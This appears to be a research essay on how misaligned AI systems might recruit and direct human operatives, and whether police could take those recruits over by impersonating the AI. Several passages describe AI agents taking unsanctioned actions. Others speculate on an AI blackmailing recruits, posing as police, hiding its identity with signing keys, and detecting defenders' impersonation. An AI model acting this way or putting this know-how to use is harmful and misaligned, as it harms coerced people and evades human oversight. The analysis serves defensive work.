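The AI systems' advantage in debate seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per message and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI pretending to be a human handler would have to slow down too, because no person can write that much that quickly. It would lose its advantage over the experts, but it would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world and could talk to many more people.

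When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These results followed single conversations, typically lasting 10 to 14 minutes, whereas a handler could write every day. But the participants were paid volunteers, and giving pennies to a respected charity is very different from committing arson. The study is good evidence that an AI could hold a recruit's attention and win arguments, but little evidence of how many people would commit crimes for it.

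### Whether an AI has already run a human network

As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no public record of an AI recruiting and directing a network of people on its own initiative. Several incidents have some of these elements. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account called Cursor Agent that posted parts of a larger task and another called Clawdia that requested an urgent delivery. Both looked automated, but a person could have been behind either. The researchers described misaligned agents hiring people as only "partially observed".

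It is also hard to show that an agent acted on its own initiative. In February 2026 an AI agent whose owner is unknown published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. *Malicious AI* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, relayed the maintainer's account. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its instructions. His objection is fair for many such stories, since an owner might have asked for the attack and then kept quiet. AISI could rule that out in its own case because it had written the instructions and could read the agents' records.

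In July 2026, OpenAI's agents recruited other AI agents while attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Notebookcheck describes how they drew one another into risky experiments. An agent with the same task and similar training is probably much easier to recruit than a person who fears prison.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an AI hired a courier while posing as a man called Sasha. If police arrested the courier, he would describe Sasha, and the case would look much like those of the Telegram recruits in Lithuania. Investigators would have to trace the messages to their source to discover that no such man existed.

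### What the recruits think they are working for

Recruits may know that they serve an AI, believe their handler is a person, or think they have an ordinary employer. Their belief affects what they would accept as proof of the handler's identity.

The allies Karnofsky describes would know they were working for an AI, since it could hardly promise them a place in its future without revealing what it is. The case of Jaswant Singh Chail is a partial precedent. In 2021 he told Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika, that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai answered "That's very wise" and told him he could do it. Krook notes that the judge considered this encouragement part of the reason for the crime. Sarai did not recruit Chail, who brought the plan to it himself. But he had confided in it at length, and he probably recognised it by its name, its manner and what it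 seemed to remember of their conversations.

A more suspicious recruit might ask for something no person could do, such as solving a hard, original mathematical problem within minutes. A correct answer would be good evidence that a powerful AI was involved, but he still wouldn't know which one, because anyone with access to an equally capable model could have forwarded the question. He might also expect an AI to remember everything, so Droujinsky's excuse that the files were in Moscow would sound odd from a machine, although AI agents do lose information when their storage fills up or a run ends.

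A recruit who takes the handler for a person will look for human evidence, such as a familiar voice, a photograph, shared memories or a joke. Mohamed Sagha had two photographs of a supposed fighter, and an AI can now produce such pictures. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI reply more slowly and briefly, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like. If the recruit noticed that a machine was writing, he would probably suspect a swindler or the police before he suspected a misaligned AI.

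A worker who thinks he has an ordinary employer needs even less, only a plausible job description, a company name or platform account, and payment when he finishes. He is an unwitting operative in the narrower sense, as Siti Aisyah was if she really believed she was making a prank show. He has no handler in mind whose identity he could check, so in practice his employer is whoever controls the account and pays him.

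All three kinds of recruit could work in one network. An AI might have a single committed ally who rented a warehouse and hired drivers in his own name. The drivers would have a human employer they could meet and telephone, so only the ally would have to judge whether the AI was genuine. Similarly, only Dylan Earl dealt with Wagner's accounts, while the men who set the fire dealt with his friends.

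### When a copy counts as the same AI

Someone who replaces a human handler is a different person with a different past. But an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly, so it is less clear what a recruit means by asking whether this is still the same AI. Suppose an AI has been directing a courier called Ana by text message, and defenders start up a copy. The copy could have the same weights, memory, secret keys or aims as her handler, and whether it counts as the same AI depends on which of these Ana means.

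Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Defenders could get them from the company that trained it, or download them if the company had published them. By this standard their copy would count as Ana's handler, even though it would have no information about her. The standard is also far too broad, because thousands of people may be using the same weights at once to write essays and fix software. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 seems to have taken unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs. The tasks differed somewhat, but the same weights did not always produce the same behavior.

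A running agent includes much more than its weights. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, each had an owner, a machine, permanent storage and accounts for email and chat. An agent's memory is mostly what it has written to such storage and the record of its current conversation. If defenders seized that storage and gave it to their copy, the copy would know what the handler had promised Ana and how the two usually talked. It would pass every test based on their shared past before the seizure.

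From then on the two would have separate histories, and the original, if still running, would know things that the copy did not. A different AI model could answer most of Ana's questions by reading the stored messages, much as a new officer reads a file. Her handler might also have changed models without any interference from defenders, since an AI could move its notes to a newer one overnight.

A secret key distinguishes the original AI from a copy more clearly. If the AI created a private key after it started work and signed every message to Ana with it, defenders who had the weights could not produce a valid signature unless they also seized the machine where the AI kept the key. A person can memorise a password and refuse to reveal it, but a running AI has to store its key where its software can read it.

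Keys and accounts can also pass from one agent to another. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Anyone who treated those accounts as proof of identity would have mistaken several agents for one.

Aims would probably matter most to a recruit who believed in the AI's cause, and they are the hardest to check. An exact copy might well have the same aims as the original, which could make it dangerous for defenders to use, since it might try to warn Ana or do its work badly. Defenders could retrain it to cooperate, but retraining changes the weights. They could also leave the weights alone and give it new instructions, so that it passed every check Ana knew how to make and still worked for the police. AlphaBay's users had the same problem with DeSnake, whose key and memories could not show whether he had changed sides.

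The real handler may not be a single agent either. OpenAI's agents formed teams with their "exact duplicates", as the independent evaluator METR called them in a passage quoted in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026). An AI that ran 50 copies of itself might have a different one write to Ana each day. If two copies gave her conflicting orders because they had not shared their notes, both orders would be genuine.

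For an operative who wants to avoid the police, keys and memory together are better evidence than weights, because defenders can reproduce them only by seizing something private. But Ana most needs to know who controls the machine now, and she could not learn that even from a perfect copy of all the data on it.

### What model fingerprinting can establish

Model fingerprinting is a way to identify which model produced an answer. An investigator who has the model's weights can compare them directly with those of known models. Otherwise, the investigator can send the unknown system unusual questions and compare its answers with those of known models, because each model tends to choose words differently. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a secret reply to a secret question.

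Suppose one model gives a characteristic answer to each of a set of odd questions 40% of the time, and other models do so 10% of the time. An investigator asks a suspected handler ten of these questions and gets the characteristic answer four times. If the answers are independent, this result is

(0.4 ÷ 0.1)⁴ × (0.6 ÷ 0.9)⁶ ≈ 22

times as likely from that model as from another. With 12 characteristic answers to 30 questions, the figure is about 11,000. The percentages are invented, but they show how many small differences can add up to strong evidence about the model.

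The same test cannot distinguish two copies of a model. A copy run by defenders would also give the characteristic answer 40% of the time, so any result would be equally likely from either. An impostor without a copy could forward the questions to the real model, if it was publicly available, and send back its replies. A genuine handler might fail the test because it had moved to a newer model or received further training. Ana would also need a known sample of the model for comparison, and most couriers would not have one or think to get one.

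Fingerprinting is more useful for finding out whether an AI is behind an account and which company trained it. Investigators can also look for less technical traces. In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for signs of agents believed to be OpenAI's, such as their odd names. Within hours of a Reuters report on those agents, he was sharing sites the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Such names are good clues until someone imitates them, which they can do without access to the model.

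## Whether defenders could take over an AI's recruits by claiming to be it

Defenders could also do the imitating themselves. Suppose Ana and 19 other people work for a misaligned AI, and the police write to all of them in its name, hoping to direct them from then on. The plan depends on six premises:

1. The recruits know the AI only through messages.
2. Defenders can find the recruits and reach them.
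3. Defenders can imitate the AI.
4. The recruits will not authenticate it properly.
5. The AI will not notice the breach and repair it in time.
6. The recruits will follow the new instructions.

If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones above it were, the plan would have only about a 26% chance of working (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

There is no public record of anyone trying this, and apparently no published analysis of the idea. Lawfare has discussed AI as a counterintelligence problem, but it treats the AI itself as the suspect, comparing it with Robert Hanssen and the CIA traitor Aldrich Ames. The arguments for and against the plan therefore have to draw on related subjects. The spy cases are evidence of how people treat a false human handler, but they apply to an AI handler only by analogy. Studies of chatbot users are evidence of how people react when an AI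 changes, but those users were not criminals at risk of prison. How a misaligned AI would defend its network is conjecture.

### Recruits know the AI only through messages

Everything Ana knows about her handler came through a screen, so someone impersonating it wouldn't have to look the part, as Miguel did when he met Manuel Rocha in person, posing as a Cuban officer. Dylan Earl's case is good evidence that people will commit serious crimes for a handler they know only through a screen.

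But an AI could give its recruits much more evidence of its identity than Privet Bot gave Earl. It could talk to Ana every day in the same voice. It could also show her what it can do, for instance by unlocking a door at the moment it had promised. Defenders could not easily copy such acts, even if they imitated its prose perfectly.

Human intermediaries are a bigger problem for the plan, because a message from "the AI" would mean nothing to drivers whom a human ally had hired in his own name. The plan is therefore most likely to work on people the AI hires itself, one at a time. An AI that feared impersonation would have a reason to hire through intermediaries, although each intermediary could also identify others to the police.

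### Defenders can find the recruits and reach them

An AI that hires strangers has to advertise, send messages and pay, which leaves traces. Mehta and Deshkumar's screening rules, for example, picked out suspicious jobs on RentAHuman. Defenders who seized a machine containing the AI's contacts might find everyone at once, as the Dutch police did when they copied Hansa's database.

But if the police know who Ana is, they can usually watch her, arrest her or knock on her door. Impersonating the handler is useful mainly when they can write to recruits they can't identify, or when arresting one would make the others scatter. The police are more likely to start with one arrested courier and his phone. They could use the phone to pose as the courier to the AI, but that is different from posing as the AI to its recruits, and the phone might not name any other recruits.

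Defenders who have already penetrated an AI's network deeply could plausibly take over its recruits by claiming to be the AI, but if they have only glimpsed the network, they would first have to do most of the work of penetrating it.

### Defenders can imitate the AI

Defenders might get a copy of the handler's model from the company that trained it, but not the handler's memory of Ana or its secret keys.

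An experiment on AI resellers suggests that the old messages may affect style more than the choice of model does. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied what happens when a reseller quietly switches a conversation from an expensive model to a cheaper one. A program that recognises models by their writing identified DeepSeek 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% of the time when it took over from Claude Sonnet after four turns. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the figure fell from 87% to 54%. The replacement picks up the style of the earlier messages, and the effect was still there six turns later. Defenders who had Ana's messages might therefore get a fair imitation of Ana's style even from the wrong model.

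Tian also developed a better test, which sends the same conversation to the genuine model several times and checks whether the suspicious reply stands out from the model's answers. After four turns, this detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine conversations. But like other fingerprinting methods, it could not distinguish Ana's handler from a copy of the same model. Asking the AI what it is would not help her either, since DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

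These detectors were programs, and Ana might notice things that they do not measure. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes, as a theory to test, that people recognise a familiar AI by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour and its history with them, and that some of these details count for much more than others. On this theory, a replacement that changes none of the important details cannot affect the user's judgement unless the user learns about it some other way.

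Users of companion chatbots do notice some changes. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay without telling users, and companions that had flirted the day before answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and found that negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Many users felt they had lost their original companion. The company later let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

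A blunt refusal is easy to spot, and people who noticed no change had no reason to post about it. The differences were subtler when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back within days. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that about 27% of 1,482 protest posts expressed this kind of attachment. Users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

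OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as its *Model Release Notes* (2026) had announced two weeks earlier. It had already tried to build GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but people with AI companions told Semafor that the new models did not communicate in the same way (*Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*). If the company that made GPT-4o could not satisfy these users with a substitute, defenders might struggle to do so too.

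But all of them knew about the change, so nobody can tell what they would have noticed without the announcement. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and many protesters were also angry with OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) used a larger collection of posts, in which the biggest group of themes, about 30%, combined people's experiences with the model and their views of the company's response.

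A closer parallel to a secret replacement came in September 2025, when OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT conversations to a stricter model partway through. The Decoder reported that the company did not notify users of the switch. One user's technical analysis suggested that even harmless personal messages could trigger it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the model could change from one message to the next, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. It is unclear how many users had suspected nothing, but a few noticed the change and told others, even though the stricter model was continuing the same conversation.

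Humans posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in January 2026. The site's database was unprotected, so people could post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous activity from human-prompted activity by timing, because agents left to themselves posted on a regular schedule, while people prompted them at irregular times. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Six sensations had made Moltbook famous, including an agent religion and manifestos against humanity, and Li traced four of them to accounts with irregular timing.

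Irregular timing does not prove that a person was involved, since a computer fault can also disrupt a schedule. Influence is also broader than impersonation. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the typical Moltbook agent as a persona that its owner had programmed, though it also found people bypassing the site's verification to spread spam. Still, many readers around the world mistook human work for spontaneous machine behaviour. They had no earlier relationship with those agents, so Moltbook is evidence that people can pass as an AI, but only an analogy for passing as the particular AI Ana knows.

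These cases make the premise fairly plausible if defenders have the AI's memory, and doubtful if they have only the model. A copy without the memory could write exactly like Ana's handler and still not know what it had asked her to do last Tuesday. It could blame a technical fault, and some people would probably accept this. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a man who excuses his companion's glitches "because he's a digital entity". But he loved that companion, and would have risked little by being wrong.

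### Recruits will not authenticate it properly

QAnon is a conspiracy theory based on the anonymous posts of "Q", who claimed to be a US government insider. Its followers spent years interpreting the posts without being able to identify the writer. The posts carried a tripcode, a string of characters that the website calculated from a password, so that readers could recognise the same writer from one day to the next.

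In March 2018 several of these codes were cracked, and rival Qs began accusing one another of being fake. *The Gospel According to Q* (Papasavva, Aliapoulios and colleagues, 2021) found that the sites where most followers read Q's posts left this quarrel out. Meanwhile the movement grew, and by September its main Reddit forum was twice as busy as the previous one had ever been, although some of the newcomers had moved there because Reddit banned the old forum.

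More than one person probably wrote as Q. Papasavva and colleagues found significant differences in writing habits between the codes. Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, compared the posts with the writing of 13 candidates and concluded that two social media activists could have written them one after the other. The evidence for the earlier writer is weaker because he stood out in only one of their two analyses, though they had reasons to trust that one more. They also cite evidence for a single author, from a study of Q's original photographs, which apparently all came from the same camera.

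Q went silent in December 2020 and returned in June 2022 with the old tripcode, a code the website generated from a user's password. Shortly before, the site had changed how it generated these codes, so even the real Q's password should have produced a new one. ADL's *After 18-Month Hiatus, New QAnon Posts Surface* (2022) explains that someone with control of the site therefore either wrote the post or knew it was coming. Close readers on Q's message board noticed and were furious. Most other followers celebrated, according to VICE News' *Q Is Back and It's Tearing the QAnon World Apart*, because they had never visited the board and got their news from influencers. A few tried to check through a second channel, waiting for Donald Trump to confirm that the posts were genuine.

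This supports the premise quite well, since most people did not check and many of those who could have learned about the problem did not. But Q wrote to the public and gave nobody a private task or a salary. Whoever took over also kept telling followers roughly what they wanted to hear. QAnon is evidence that a movement can survive a change of author, but it provides little evidence about whether followers would obey a new author who reversed the movement's aims.

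Some companion users are more careful. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people and found that many kept documents recording their shared history and used "anchor words" or codewords when a companion began to behave strangely. They wanted to restore the old personality, not catch an impostor, so they gave the AI whatever might help it recover. Ana might do the same for a forgetful handler, much as Robert Lipka talked about chess to the man whose knowledge he was testing.

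The best objection to the premise is that an AI doesn't have to rely on its recruits to check who sent a message. It could sign every message with a private key, which would stop an impostor who had the model but not the key. If the app where Ana read her messages rejected anything not signed with that key, she would not need to remember to check.

Signatures would not stop defenders who had seized the machine where the AI kept its key. They also would not help if defenders controlled Ana's phone, because the defenders could then influence which signatures it accepted. If Ana had to check signatures herself, they would protect her only when she did, and the sellers on Dream Market neglected easier precautions than that. An unwitting worker might also wonder why a delivery job required special software. So defenders could probably take over casual recruits by claiming to be the AI, but this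 may fail with the few people the AI equips to check signatures.

### The AI will not notice the breach and repair it in time

Most successful takeovers of human operatives happened when the real handler was dead or had been silent for years. Defenders would be in a similar position if they had already shut the AI down or cut it off from the internet, and its recruits were still waiting for a message. This is by far the best case for defenders, because nobody could contradict them.

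An AI that is still running could write to every recruit several times a day and compare the answers with what it expected. Even if Ana believed the impostor, she might reveal the takeover by thanking her real handler for an instruction it had never sent. Lawfare concludes from the Hanssen and Ames cases that someone who understands how an institution checks for deception can shape what the institution sees. An AI that understood the defenders' methods might likewise notice the takeover and pretend that it hadn't.

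The number of recruits makes this much worse for the defenders. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of alerting the AI, and the chances are independent. Each approach then has a 95% chance of passing unnoticed, and the chance that 20 in a row all do so is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. The AI would probably learn of at least one, although each approach on its own looked quite safe. To have a 90% chance of no alert from 20 approaches, defenders would have to reduce the risk of each to about 0.5%.

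A single alert to the AI could be enough for the defenders to lose all 20 recruits. A human handler who discovers an impostor has to decide what to do and then contact his people one at a time. An AI could warn every recruit within seconds, describe the false message and move them to new accounts. This would protect the recruits the defenders had not yet reached and might win back some they had already reached. On the figures above, defenders who went through the list in order would make about 12 approaches, on average, before the first alert or the end of the list.

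If the defenders approached all 20 recruits at once, the chance of no alert would still be 36%, but any warning would come after every recruit had received the false message instead of partway through the list. That helps if the defenders need only a quick response, but much less if they want to direct the recruits for months. They would also have to find every recruit before they began, and could not learn from an early mistake.

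The independence assumption could overstate or understate the chance of an alert. If all the messages had the same flaw, and the AI had a 5% chance of detecting it, the chance of no alert would be 95% with one recruit or with 20. But recruits who know one another might compare messages and discover a deception that none of them would have spotted alone.

The risk also grows with time. Suppose 20 deceived recruits each have a 0.1% chance per day of doing something that alerts the AI. The chance that none of them alerts it is about 55% over 30 days and 17% over 90. All these percentages are invented, but the chance of staying hidden falls quickly as people and days are added, and a defender who wants lasting control needs many of each.

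### Recruits will follow the new instructions

Someone who thinks a message comes from his handler will often follow its instructions. Mikhail Semenko left $5,000 under a bridge, and if Ukraine's security service is right, the man from Kamianske went out with a loaded gun. There is no obvious reason people would obey someone posing as an AI less than someone posing as an intelligence officer.

But the instructions defenders would most like to give would also arouse the most suspicion. Defenders would want Ana to abandon the AI's plan, reveal the other recruits or give herself up, whereas the FBI mainly asked people to talk.

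Replika users were upset because their companions suddenly refused what they had previously welcomed, not because the companions had forgotten something. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw a change in someone's morality or personality as a greater break in identity than a loss of memory. A handler that had spent months urging Ana towards sabotage and then told her to stop would be changing in the same way, and she might well begin to doubt it even if she never had before.

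An order to wait is easier to believe than an order to give up, because real operations have delays. MI5 kept Marita Perigoe harmless for years by having her collect information, though she grew impatient. However, a recruit who is waiting is still available to the real AI. Recruits would probably follow small, ordinary instructions from defenders posing as the AI, but probably not an order that reversed its aims.

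### Paid, believing, coerced and unwitting recruits

A paid recruit is probably the easiest for defenders to approach. He cares whether the money arrives, and either side can send it. If defenders gave him harmless errands at the usual rate, he would have little reason to ask questions. But he would accept the AI's next offer as readily as theirs, and if the work stopped he could find another employer on Telegram. The evidence is best for paid recruits, because many real operatives have worked for pay for handlers they never saw. The argument relies on analogy only in replacing the human handler with an AI.

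A recruit who believes in the AI's cause is likely to know the AI better and care more about whether it is genuine, so he would have more shared history to test an impostor with and more reason to warn the AI if something seemed wrong. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users and found that they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close relative. The users were enthusiasts from Reddit forums, but an AI's believers would be enthusiasts too. A believer might also badly want the handler to be real, as Rocha and Theresa Squillacote did, and so talk freely. Defenders might get a confession or a list of names. They probably could not persuade him to abandon the cause while pretending to lead it, unless they could present the retreat as part of the plan.

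Coercion works differently because the recruit need not trust the handler. Suppose the AI has stolen a hospital technician's private photographs and threatens to publish them unless he gives it access to a building. He will obey anyone who seems to have the photographs. To take him over, defenders would have to keep up the threat, which would be cruel and in many countries illegal, or tell him in the AI's name that he was free. He might suspect that the release was a test, and the real AI could still publish the photographs. But he has a strong reason to want help, so an honest offer of protection might work even though a false release would not.

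With an unwitting recruit, four or five of the six premises are almost trivially true, because he works for whoever controls the account that pays him. But defenders would hardly need to redirect him, since he might stop as soon as they told him what the job was for. If Siti Aisyah really thought she was making a prank show, telling her the truth would have been enough to keep her from taking part in the attack on Kim Jong-nam.

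This comparison is conjecture based on human cases, but it suggests that defenders could most easily take over the recruits they could also stop in simpler ways. Believers would be the hardest to take over and also the hardest to stop by other means.

### Sowing doubt or telling the truth

Defenders might do better to make recruits hesitate than to try to take them over. They could announce that somebody is sending false orders in the AI's name. They would not have to imitate the AI, hide from it or get recruits to obey them. The AI could hardly repair the damage by warning its recruits about impostors, because the warning would confirm that impostors existed. American officials hoped for a similar effect when they boasted about their cyber attacks on Islamic State.

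Sowing doubt among recruits could also backfire or have little effect. An AI that knew its recruits were worried could sign its messages and give recruits better ways to check them, which would make later impersonation harder. Frightened recruits might also obey only the handler they knew best, which would be the real one. Most followers stayed after Q's suspicious return in 2022, even though the evidence was public. Some well-known promoters did warn their audiences that Q was a "psyop", so doubts may spread further when they come from within a movement rather than from its enemies.

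Telling recruits the truth requires even less skill. The police could tell them that their handler is an AI, what it is trying to do, and what will happen to them if they stop now. This should work best on unwitting recruits and on people under threat. A paid recruit might weigh the fee against a prison sentence. The truth may not change a believer's mind, because he may already know all of this.

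Telling recruits the truth can also still work after the AI finds out. If the AI learns that defenders have told Ana what it is, it can argue with them, but it has no deception to expose. Defenders who have spent months impersonating the AI have given recruits a good reason to distrust anything they write. An authority that might later need people to believe an honest warning should consider this before it sends a false order.

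Takeover can still be worth trying if the AI is already offline, its recruits are about to do something dangerous, and the defenders hold its memory and keys. One believable message telling the recruits to wait might then stop them faster than the police could find them all. Most of the objections above apply to long-term control, which a single order does not require.

### If the AI poses as the authorities

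The AI could also use the same method and pretend to be the police. We know of no case of this either, so what follows is conjecture, but people have already done every part of it to one another. Russian recruiters posed as Ukraine's security service, and impersonators copied the CIA's instructions for contacting the agency.

An AI might pose as a detective trying to stop a misaligned AI, and persuade people to carry a parcel who would never knowingly work for one. The pretence would also explain the need for secrecy. Such requests would become more believable as the public learned more about real operations against AI networks.

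The AI might also test its own recruits. Suppose it has 100 recruits and sends each of them a false police message offering protection in return for information, while the real police have reached only ten. Of the 110 offers, ten, or about 9%, are genuine. A recruit who wants to escape would be right to suspect any offer. He might report a genuine one to the AI to prove his loyalty, and so betray the officers trying to help him. Dimitry Droujinsky used a similar test on the army lieutenant who handed in the money.

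Defenders have an advantage here that they lack when they pretend to be the AI. A recruit can check the police's claims through a channel that the sender of the message did not choose, by calling a published number, visiting a station or meeting an officer. An AI can forge a summons or a video call, but faking a staffed police station would be very hard. Checking is still frightening for the hospital technician, who may think that the AI can track his phone.
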